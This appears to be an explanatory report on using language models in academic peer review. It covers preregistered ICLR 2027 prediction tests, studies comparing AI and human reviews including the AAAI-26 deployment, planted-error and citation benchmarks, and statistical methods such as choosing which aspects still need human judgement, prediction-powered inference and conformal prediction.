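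AI also helps write the decisions. By the word-frequency method, 49% of the area chairs' meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-aided. Papers with an AI-aided meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than others with similar ratings in the same research area. The study can't show whether AI influenced the decisions, since area chairs may use it more often when they write up an acceptance. If AI did influence them, a model that predicts such decisions is partly predicting another model's output.

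### Registering predictions before the decision

The strongest protection against leakage through the model's memory is to make the predictions while the papers are still under review, because the model can't remember decisions that haven't been made. The researchers also have to choose the papers, prompts, model versions and scoring rules in advance, so that they can't later pick the ones that happen to work.

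Guo has done this for ICLR 2027, with four analysis plans and a scoring script. The OpenTimestamps service recorded a digital fingerprint of each file in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that is almost impossible to alter. If anyone changed a file later, its fingerprint would no longer match. Guo wrote three of the plans before reviewing the new papers they cover. The fourth plan reuses existing reviews to test whether percentile cutoffs set separately for each model version improve agreement with the decisions.

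The largest test has GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra review 1,000 randomly drawn submissions. A smaller one adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on some of its 143 papers. Guo set out in advance how to interpret the results:

| Question | How Guo will answer it |
|---|---|
| Do a model's percentiles predict acceptance as well as one person's initial rating? | Comparable if the AUCs are within 0.05, better or worse if they are at least 0.10 apart |
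| Do the percentiles add anything to the average initial human rating? | A regression that includes both |
| Are the model's ratings informative? | Yes if the AUC is at least 0.70, no if it is 0.60 or less |
| Do two versions of a model rank papers equally well? | Yes if their AUCs are within 0.05 |

The second question may matter most to a conference, because a model could predict decisions well and still add nothing to the reviews the conference already has.

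There are no results on these questions yet. Guo expects the decisions on 16 December 2026, a week later than the date in ICLR's author guidelines, and will report the results after that. Two of the registered tests did not need the decisions. One confirmed that newer versions of Claude Opus and Gemini accept far fewer papers. In the other, both GPT models placed papers first posted online from July 2026 onwards about five percentiles higher than earlier papers with similar human ratings. The cause is unclear, but the models don't seem to be favouring papers they have seen before, since the later papers are less likely to be in their training data.

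Even the largest test may be too small to answer the first question. If ICLR accepts about 27% of papers, as it did in 2026, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two AUCs near 0.7 will be about 0.05 with 1,000 papers and about 0.13 with 143. A margin of 0.05 is small enough to detect a difference of 0.10 but barely small enough to show that a model and a person are comparable.

Registration also doesn't solve some of the other problems. The person's rating will have influenced the decision and the model's will not, so a tie would suggest that the model is the better judge. AI-written reviews and meta-reviews could bias the result in the model's favour. All the papers also have public preprints, which Guo could find for only 29% of the submissions checked. Submissions with preprints had slightly higher ratings than the rest (2.19 compared with 2.01 on the four-point scale), so the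 results may not hold for the whole conference.

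## When AI reviews are judged better than human reviews

Guo's registered tests will compare models with ICLR's decisions, and most of the studies so far compare them with human ratings or comments. These tests measure *fidelity*, or how closely a model reproduces what human reviewers do. Fidelity differs from *quality*, which is how well a review assesses the paper and helps its readers. A model that spots an error the other reviewers missed writes a better review, but one that agrees less with theirs.

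Ratings have the same problem. Suppose that reviewers' ratings reflect a paper's real quality (with a variance of 1), a taste for fashionable topics that all reviewers share but that has nothing to do with quality (0.5), and personal opinion (3). Two reviewers would have a realistic correlation of 1/3. A model that judged quality perfectly would correlate with the mean of three reviewers at

1 / √(1 + 0.5 + 3/3) = 0.63

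A model that also had the reviewers' taste for fashion would reach

1.5 / √(1.5 × 2.5) = 0.77

An agreement study would therefore pick the second model, although its ratings correlate with real quality at only 0.82.

In preference studies, a judge picks the better of two reviews, so an AI review can beat a human one. The result depends on who the judge is and whether they know the paper well enough to tell a good criticism from one that only sounds plausible.

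### AI reviews against paid experts

The most one-sided result comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who read the whole anonymised paper and write at least a page and a half of suggestions. The study used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which gave 124 papers and 134 reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

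Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions: with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then judged the AI and human reviews. It ranked each pair overall and in each relevant area, such as methods or sources, and scored every review from 0 to 10. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 saw each pair in both orders, and that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

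King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. Three former journal editors also judged ten random pairs without knowing that a model had written one of the reviews. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, according to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026).

The editors probably did prefer the AI reviews, but the size of that preference is uncertain. If the 30 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 95%. But all three editors judged the same ten pairs, and if their opinions of a pair were very similar, the interval could be as wide as 56% to 97%.

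### Whether the judges were in a position to know

GPT-5.5 might judge other models' reviews better only because of their writing style. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, both after this rewriting and among reviews of similar length.

Rewriting changes the style of a review but not its substance. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, cites earlier criticism that AI judges are unreliable because AIs think alike. The study of conference abstracts described earlier gives this some support, since its three models agreed well with one another about impact but less well with people. If Claude and GPT-5.5 share an idea of what a good review contains, using a judge from another company doesn't remove the bias. The editors' choices are better evidence on this point.

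But Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they could not judge the scientific depth of the reviews. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays other critics' concern that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. A detailed and confident criticism can impress readers who have not checked whether it is correct.

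GPT-5.5 made its overall rankings from the reviews alone, so they have the same weakness. In a later check reported by Dolan, it also received the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and contained no invented sources. The AI reviews therefore don't seem to have won by making things up. It is less clear that they raised the most important points, which only a specialist who had read the paper could judge.

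Claude's training data may also have included work published after a paper's submission, perhaps the final version of the paper. King and Worthington tested for this separately and kept their conclusion.

Erz lists two further problems. A model wrote the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, which should affect GPT-5.5's results on each dimension more than the editors' choices. Few of the papers were qualitative, which makes it harder to apply the findings to fields such as history or ethnography.

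The task was also narrower than ordinary peer review. rapidPeer tells reviewers to help the author rather than concentrate on whether the paper is good enough for a journal. The study therefore compares only the reviewers' advice, and King and Worthington did not measure whether that advice led to better papers.

### The AAAI-26 deployment

The largest real-world trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. The conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and the AI did not replace any human reviewers.

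The system used GPT-5 in several stages. In five of them, GPT-5 examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, with tools for running code and searching the web where these would help. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

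Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each review, AI or human, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The 5,834 responses favoured the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The table gives the eight differences that Biswas and colleagues spell out:

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average | Better reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 | AI |
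| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 | AI |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 | AI |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 | AI |
| Was thorough | +0.48 | AI |
| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 | Human |
| Made technical errors | +0.22 | Human |
| Gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 | Human |

(For the last three statements, more agreement means a worse review.)

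The respondents saw the AI reviews as better at finding errors in papers but also as more likely to contain errors themselves. This can happen if an AI review makes many more points than a human review and most of them are right.

The overall averages can mislead because different mixes of people answered the two sets of questions. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose authors gave every review a 0 for thoroughness and committee members gave every review a 0.5. The AI reviews would then appear 0.18 points more thorough, even though each group rated both kinds the same. Biswas and colleagues also compared the two kinds of review within each group and found a stronger preference for AI reviews among authors than among committee members, so the mix of respondents can't explain the whole result.

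The low response rate is a bigger concern. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Authors also had less reason to resent the AI review, since it couldn't recommend rejection. But authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, so disappointment over rejection isn't the only explanation.

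About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

In 320 written comments, the most common complaint specific to the trial was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, a shallow understanding of the research area and factual errors. Some of these errors came from misread equations and tables.

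Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the AAAI-26 results don't account for the human reviewers' own use of AI. If many of them had a model write their reviews, the survey partly compared a carefully built AI system with whatever models those reviewers had used.

Verma's own research shows that a useful model can still give unreliable verdicts. In it, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. GPT-5, the model behind the AAAI-26 reviews, accepted nearly two-thirds of them, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the other models accepted almost everything. Verma's prompts were much simpler than the AAAI-26 system, but AAAI-26 was probably right to leave scores out of its AI reviews.

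### Why journal studies disagree

Results from journals are less favourable to AI. King and Worthington cite two comparisons with opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, without telling them which reviews were AI-written. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

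In a third study, by Lemberger and colleagues, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, according to Li. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not judge AI reviews to be better. The AAAI-26 survey is an exception, which Li partly attributes to the conference not making authors answer the AI's comments point by point. Authors can more easily appreciate a long list of minor criticisms when they don't have to respond to each one.

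These studies differ in so many ways that their results may not conflict. The *BMJ Open* study compared the points in the reviews, whereas the cardiology editors rated the reviews' quality. The models, fields and human reviewers also differed. It would help to have authors, editors and independent specialists judge the same pairs of reviews. Authors know the paper best but, as Li acknowledges, they may prefer whichever review requires less work from them.

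Another option is to judge each criticism separately, so that a few good points can't hide many bad ones. Expert scientists did this for CMU Paper Reviewer, a reviewing tool. In a comparison of full reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. By comparison, another human reviewer of the same standard as the others would beat the best of them only 33% of the time on a paper with two reviewers, or 25% with three, ignoring ties.

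### Planted errors

With planted errors, which *Beyond Imitation* also used, nobody has to decide which review is better. Biswas and colleagues built a test of this kind called SPECS. GPT-5.4 altered the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference to create 783 errors, each in a separate version of a paper. Another model then judged whether a review explicitly identified the error. The comparison was between the AAAI-26 system and a single prompt:

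| Type of error | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

Errors about a paper's significance were the hardest to find, which fits the complaints in the survey. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of these errors, but part of the problem was that the final review left some of those out.

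The test has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the system finds more errors than people do. It also lacks a useful control, because all 5,481 reviews were of altered papers. The system could get credit for finding an error in a paper's motivation when it would have criticised the motivation anyway. Reviewing the original papers too, and subtracting the share that drew the same criticism, would correct for this.

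Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but doubts that tests of this skill resemble ordinary reviewing. For example, Brian and colleagues planted errors in clinical trials and compared whether AI or human reviewers found more, which Li says has little in common with typical reviewing in the life sciences. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a study by Zhang and Abernethy (2025) that instead tested models as quality checkers on withdrawn papers, which contain real errors. The strongest reasoning models did best, but Zhang and Abernethy still recommended human oversight.

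### Later citations

Citations offer a standard that doesn't depend on the original reviewers' opinions. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, as reviewers of papers from OpenReview. For the subset of papers with five years of citation data, scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correlated with citation counts at 0.21, compared with 0.14 for human scores. The models' scores correlated with the human scores at less than 0.16, so gpt-oss-120b's scores matched later citations more closely than they matched reviewers' scores.

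Neither kind of score predicts citations well, since correlations of 0.21 and 0.14 correspond to about 4% and 2% of the variation. The difference of 0.07 between them may also be due to chance. In a later test on the same subset of papers, Akella and colleagues had matched results for 339 papers from gpt-oss-120b and 976 from another model. With samples of that size, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly 0.14 or 0.08, both larger than the difference itself.

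Akella and colleagues also tested whether scores could identify papers in the top 1% of their field by citations. The AUC was 0.600 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.573 for human reviewers and 0.526 for a Qwen model. But the selection of papers put the human reviewers at a disadvantage. The sample included highly cited papers that reviewers had rated either high or low, but it included less-cited papers only if reviewers had rated them high. If reviewers could give only a high or a low rating, their AUC on this sample could not exceed 0.5, because every less-cited paper would have a high rating.

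Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of quality. gpt-oss-120b tended to give lower scores to papers that disrupted their fields (a correlation of −0.21), more so than human reviewers did (−0.09). It may partly have favoured conventional work on popular subjects, which can attract citations quickly.

The models might also have learned from their training data which papers became famous, since a paper must be at least five years old to have a five-year citation count. Akella and colleagues suggest instead that models detect clear writing, broad use of the literature or fashionable topics. It does seem unlikely that the models had memorized most of the top papers, since a model that had should have scored an AUC well above 0.600.

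But it would take very little memory to produce the model's small advantage. Suppose that a model recognises a share m of the top papers and ranks them above all the others, and that on the rest it does only as well as the human reviewers. Its AUC would be

m + (1 − m) × 0.573

This reaches 0.600 when m is 0.063, so remembering about one in sixteen of the top papers would be enough. The same doubt applies to ReviewGuard, a model that predicts the long-term citations of rejected papers. Scalene, a newsletter on peer review, describes the model as accurate.

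Scores produced before the citations existed would rule out both memory and hindsight. The percentiles Guo collected for ICLR 2027 submissions would qualify, but five-year citation counts for those papers won't be available until about 2032.

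## Which aspects still need a human judgement

In the AAAI-26 survey, respondents rated the AI reviews highly for finding technical errors but often complained about the reviews' assessments of novelty, significance and impact. A conference could respond with *partial substitution*, in which a model scores every aspect of a paper and people judge only a few. Tan and colleagues used their ten-aspect scheme to study how to choose those few.

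In the proposed system, a reviewer would write a few sentences about each chosen aspect, and a language model would turn those sentences into a score and a reason code. Reviewers wouldn't enter scores themselves, because people use scales differently and the predictor learned from scores that a model had extracted. For the other aspects, the predictor would have only the AI's assessment. The area chair would see which aspects no person had judged and could ask for more judgements or a full review.

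### Why disagreement is a poor guide

An aspect can have very different AI and human scores and still not need a human judgement. Some disagreements are predictable, so a conference can correct them without asking anyone, and others make no difference to the rating. Tan and colleagues point out that a rule based on disagreement would select an aspect with very different scores even if neither score had any connection with the rating.

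The method for extracting human scores probably adds to the problem, because it counts unmentioned aspects as a neutral 0.50. If the model gives a paper 0.80 for ethics and no reviewer mentions ethics, the recorded disagreement is 0.30, although no reviewer disagreed with the model.

### Deriving the linear rule

A better rule would measure how much a human judgement improves the prediction of the rating. Tan and colleagues derive one for a linear predictor, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results.

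1. *Restate the goal.* Let P be the best prediction of the rating Y from the available scores. The variance of Y then splits into the part that P captures and the part it misses:

   Var(Y) = Var(P) + average squared error

   Var(Y) is fixed, so the human aspect that reduces the error most is the one that raises Var(P) most.

2. *Remove what the AI signal already predicts.* Use the AI signal A to predict the human score for aspect j, and subtract that prediction from the actual score:

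   uⱼ = Hⱼ − (prediction of Hⱼ from A)

   The remainder, uⱼ, is what a person would add. It has no correlation with any of the AI's scores.

3. *Predict the rating from A and the remainder:*

   P = c + γ·A + βⱼuⱼ

Here γ·A is a weighted sum of the AI's scores, and βⱼ is the number of rating points associated with a one-unit change in the remainder, uⱼ. Because uⱼ and A are uncorrelated, γ is the same whichever human aspect is added.

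4. *Compare the aspects.* The variances of uncorrelated parts add up:

   Var(P) = Var(γ·A) + βⱼ² Var(uⱼ)

   The first term is the same for every aspect, so only the second matters:

   value of aspect j = βⱼ² Var(uⱼ)

This value is also the amount by which the human judgement reduces the average squared error. (In the actual study, each human aspect consists of a score, a reason code and a record of whether the reviewer discussed it, so βⱼ and uⱼ are lists of numbers, but the reasoning is the same.)

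### Two invented aspects

Suppose a model's clarity scores are always exactly 0.2 higher than the human scores. The average disagreement is 0.2, but subtracting 0.2 from the model's score gives the human score exactly. Asking a person to score clarity therefore adds nothing, however much clarity affects the rating.

For the evidence aspect, suppose the same model gives nearly every paper 0.60, while people give half of the papers 0.45 and the other half 0.75. The average disagreement is only 0.15, but the model's score barely differs between the two halves, so the remainder is about ±0.15 and has a variance of 0.0225. If β is 4, the value of a human judgement is 4² × 0.0225 = 0.36. Without it, the predicted rating would be about 0.6 points too high for half of the papers and 0.6 too low for the rest.

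A rule based on disagreement would send the reviewer to clarity, where the answer is already known. The linear rule chooses evidence.

Choosing the aspect with the largest coefficient doesn't work either, because an aspect's value also depends on the variance of the remainder. If the coefficient is 8 but that variance is only 0.0004, the value is less than 0.03.

### Results on ICLR papers

Tan and colleagues tested these rules on their 3,408 papers from ICLR 2019 and 2021 (1,995 for GPT-4.1). The table gives the mean absolute error in predicting the average human rating, using ridge regression and three human aspects per paper unless stated:

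| Way of choosing the aspects | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human aspects, AI signal only | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Largest coefficient | 0.564 | 0.607 | 0.682 |
| At random | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Largest predicted disagreement | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.555 |
| Separate choice for each paper | 0.485 | 0.493 | 0.522 |
| Linear rule | 0.475 | 0.467 | 0.510 |
| Fixed list | 0.475 | 0.467 | 0.510 |
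| All ten human aspects, no AI signal | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.497 |

The linear rule always chose claims and evidence, originality, and significance. Human judgements of these three aspects, combined with the AI signal, did nearly as well as human judgements of all ten. Choosing aspects by predicted disagreement did about as well as choosing at random for two of the models. For Gemini, it did much better than random but still worse than the linear rule.

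The linear rule and the fixed list have identical errors because they contain the same three aspects. With only two aspects, the rule sometimes chose significance instead of the list's originality, but it was never significantly better than the list. When the rule learned from 2019 papers and was tested on 2021 papers, the list did slightly better. A conference with similar papers could therefore skip the statistics and ask everyone about the same three aspects.

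Most of the improvement came from a single aspect. For GPT-5-mini, adding the human score for claims and evidence cut the error from 0.711 to 0.520. Adding a second aspect lowered it to 0.486, a third to 0.475 and a fourth to 0.474.

Tan and colleagues suggest that inexpensive models are less reliable at judging evidence and novelty than at judging surface qualities such as clarity. Another possible explanation is that the extracted score for evidence partly reflects the reviewer's overall verdict, since reviewers who dislike a paper often say that its claims lack support. The rule may also leave out an aspect that the AI judges poorly, because that aspect has little effect on ratings or overlaps with one already on the list.

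When the target was a held-out reviewer's rating, using all ten aspects gave an improvement of only a few hundredths of a rating point, and three aspects still gave about 89–95% of that improvement.

### Whether different papers need different questions

A theory paper and an experimental paper might need human attention in different places. To test this, Tan and colleagues sorted the papers by how often they used words such as "theorem" and "dataset", and fitted the linear rule separately for each type. With two aspects per paper, the rule for theory papers included significance instead of originality in all 20 random splits for GPT-5-mini and 14 for Gemini, but in only three for GPT-4.1. The switch makes some sense, but the separate rules didn't reliably improve predictions. They were significantly better than the fixed list in two of 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 12.

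The method can find such differences when they are large enough. In a simulation with three types of paper, the AI's score was useless for one important aspect, which differed by type. After training on 4,000 simulated papers, a rule that chose two aspects for each paper had an average squared error 17% lower than that of the best possible fixed pair. The ICLR result therefore seems to be due more to the ICLR papers and the ten broad aspects than to a weakness in the method.

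The list is also based on three inexpensive models, and a stronger model might need human help with different aspects. In Guo's data, for example, later Claude models criticised novelty much more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. A conference that changed its model would have to work out the list again.

No live reviewers took part in the study, and the human scores usually combined several old reviews per paper. With scores from one reviewer, the AI signal plus two aspects had an error of 0.632 to 0.708 on the ordinary target, much closer to the error of the AI signal alone. Tan and colleagues make no claim about time saved, since reviewers have to read the paper however few questions they answer. They suggest that shorter assignments would let a conference match questions to expertise, for example by sending questions about claims to a methods expert and questions about novelty to someone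 who knows the field.

### Why ethics needs a guaranteed place

The linear rule never selected ethics at the budgets tested. Hardly any reviews discuss ethics, so its human score is almost always the neutral 0.50 and varies too little to help much in predicting ratings.

Suppose that reviewers raise a serious ethical concern about 3% of papers, which lowers the human score for those papers from 0.50 to 0.10. The variance is then 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.40² = 0.0047, about a fifth of the variance for evidence in the invented example. The real figure would usually be lower, because often only one of a paper's reviewers raises the concern. Yet that 3% may badly need a human judgement, for instance when a study used private medical records without consent. The rule minimises the average error in ratings, which is the wrong measure for a rare problem with serious consequences.

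Tan and colleagues therefore recommend *protecting* ethics, meaning that a person always judges it, whichever aspects the rule selects. They suggest that each venue choose its own protected aspects, and mention safety, privacy and legal compliance as other candidates. Each protected aspect takes up one of the questions available for a paper. With GPT-5-mini and three questions per paper, protecting ethics raised the error from 0.475 to 0.487. With four questions, the error rose only from 0.474 to 0.475, so asking about ethics as well as the three selected aspects barely reduces accuracy.

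### What random full reviews would catch

Under partial substitution, nobody checks the AI's scores for most aspects. A model can make the same mistake on thousands of papers, while a person's mistakes tend to affect only a few. For example, a model might give high reproducibility scores to every paper that contains a promise to release code, even if the code is never released.

Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random sample of papers a full human review, which would expose repeated errors in aspects that people no longer judge. It would also supply the data needed to update the selection rule when an aspect off the list becomes important. They also advise collecting the human judgement before showing the reviewer the AI's reasons, so the AI doesn't influence the answer.

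Human review of a random sample of papers is much better at catching a model's common errors than its rare ones. If a model misjudges reproducibility in 5% of papers, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one such error. If it misses a serious ethical problem in one paper out of 1,000, a sample of that size has only about a 10% chance of including one, so random review is not enough to guard against ethical problems.

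### Correcting averages with a small human sample

A small random sample of human scores can also correct the AI's average score. The best-known method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain for general use. For an average, the formula is short:

estimate = (average AI score on papers without human scores) + (average of human score minus AI score on papers with both)

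Suppose a model rates 7,000 submissions and people rate a random 400 of them. The model's average on the other 6,600 is 6.6. On the 400, the human ratings average 1.5 points lower than the model's. The estimated average human rating for the submissions is then 6.6 − 1.5 = 5.1.

If the method's assumptions hold, poor AI scores make the estimate less precise but never systematically wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that there is no systematic error for yes-or-no verdicts, whatever the sample size.

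The gain in precision depends on the correlation, r, between the AI's scores and the human ones. With a very large number of AI scores and the best weighting, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction r². In Qin and colleagues' ICLR 2024 data, the correlation was about 0.38 with the basic prompt. At that level, adding the AI scores to 400 human ratings would improve precision only about as much as adding 67 more human ratings. At a correlation of 0.7, it would be equivalent to adding nearly 400.

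As Song and colleagues note, a model that gives every paper the same score adds no information. In the basic version of PPI, poor scores can make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to uninformative scores, but it can still make the estimate worse when there are few human ratings. For data that follow a bell curve, it helps only if the correlation between model scores and human ratings exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human ratings, or about 0.14 for 50 ratings. More complicated estimates need larger samples. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), which estimated relationships between variables rather than simple averages, found that correction methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert annotations.

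The guarantee requires the human sample to be representative, which at a conference means choosing the papers at random. It would no longer hold if reviewers picked promising papers. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini overrated weak papers and slightly underrated strong ones, so a correction based on strong papers would raise its ratings, when most of them need lowering.

The model also must not have trained on the human scores used to correct it. In a test with housing data, Song and colleagues trained a predictor partly on the data they then used for the correction. Some of the resulting 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only about half the time. They warn that users of large language models often can't check this condition, because developers don't disclose the training data. Using new submissions avoids most of this problem.

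### Why a corrected average doesn't settle a single paper

PPI can estimate the average rating at a conference, the average in one research area, or how far a model's ratings are from people's on one aspect. It can't show whether a particular paper's rating is right. In the invented example, a small sample would show that the clarity scores are 0.2 too high, and subtracting 0.2 would correct every paper's score. The same method would give the right average for evidence, but nearly every paper would still have the same evidence score.

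Real ratings fall between those extremes. Correcting DeepSeek-V3.2's average in Qin and colleagues' data would still leave a gap between its rating and the human average, with a standard deviation of about 1.16 points. More human ratings would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't reduce that gap.

*Conformal prediction* puts a range around each AI score. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) describes a version that uses a separate set of papers with human scores. For each paper, this version measures how far the AI's score is from the human one. It then finds the distance that covers, say, 90% of cases and extends the range that far on both sides of every new AI score. If the new papers resemble those in that set, about 90% of the ranges will contain the human score, though the method can't show which ones.

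More elaborate versions give some items wider ranges than others, which could help a conference decide where to use human reviewers. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four language models as judges on four criteria and found that the width of the range depended much more on the criterion than on the model. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and criterion, the judge's average error rose steadily with the width.

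For overall ratings, the ranges would be too wide to support many decisions. If DeepSeek's remaining errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range would extend about 1.9 points either side of the corrected rating. For a paper with a corrected rating of 5.5, the range for the human average would be 3.6 to 7.4. In Tan and colleagues' data, ICLR 2019 rejected 204 of the 205 papers that averaged 4 or less and accepted all 43 that averaged 7.5 or more, so this range covers almost every paper whose outcome was in doubt.
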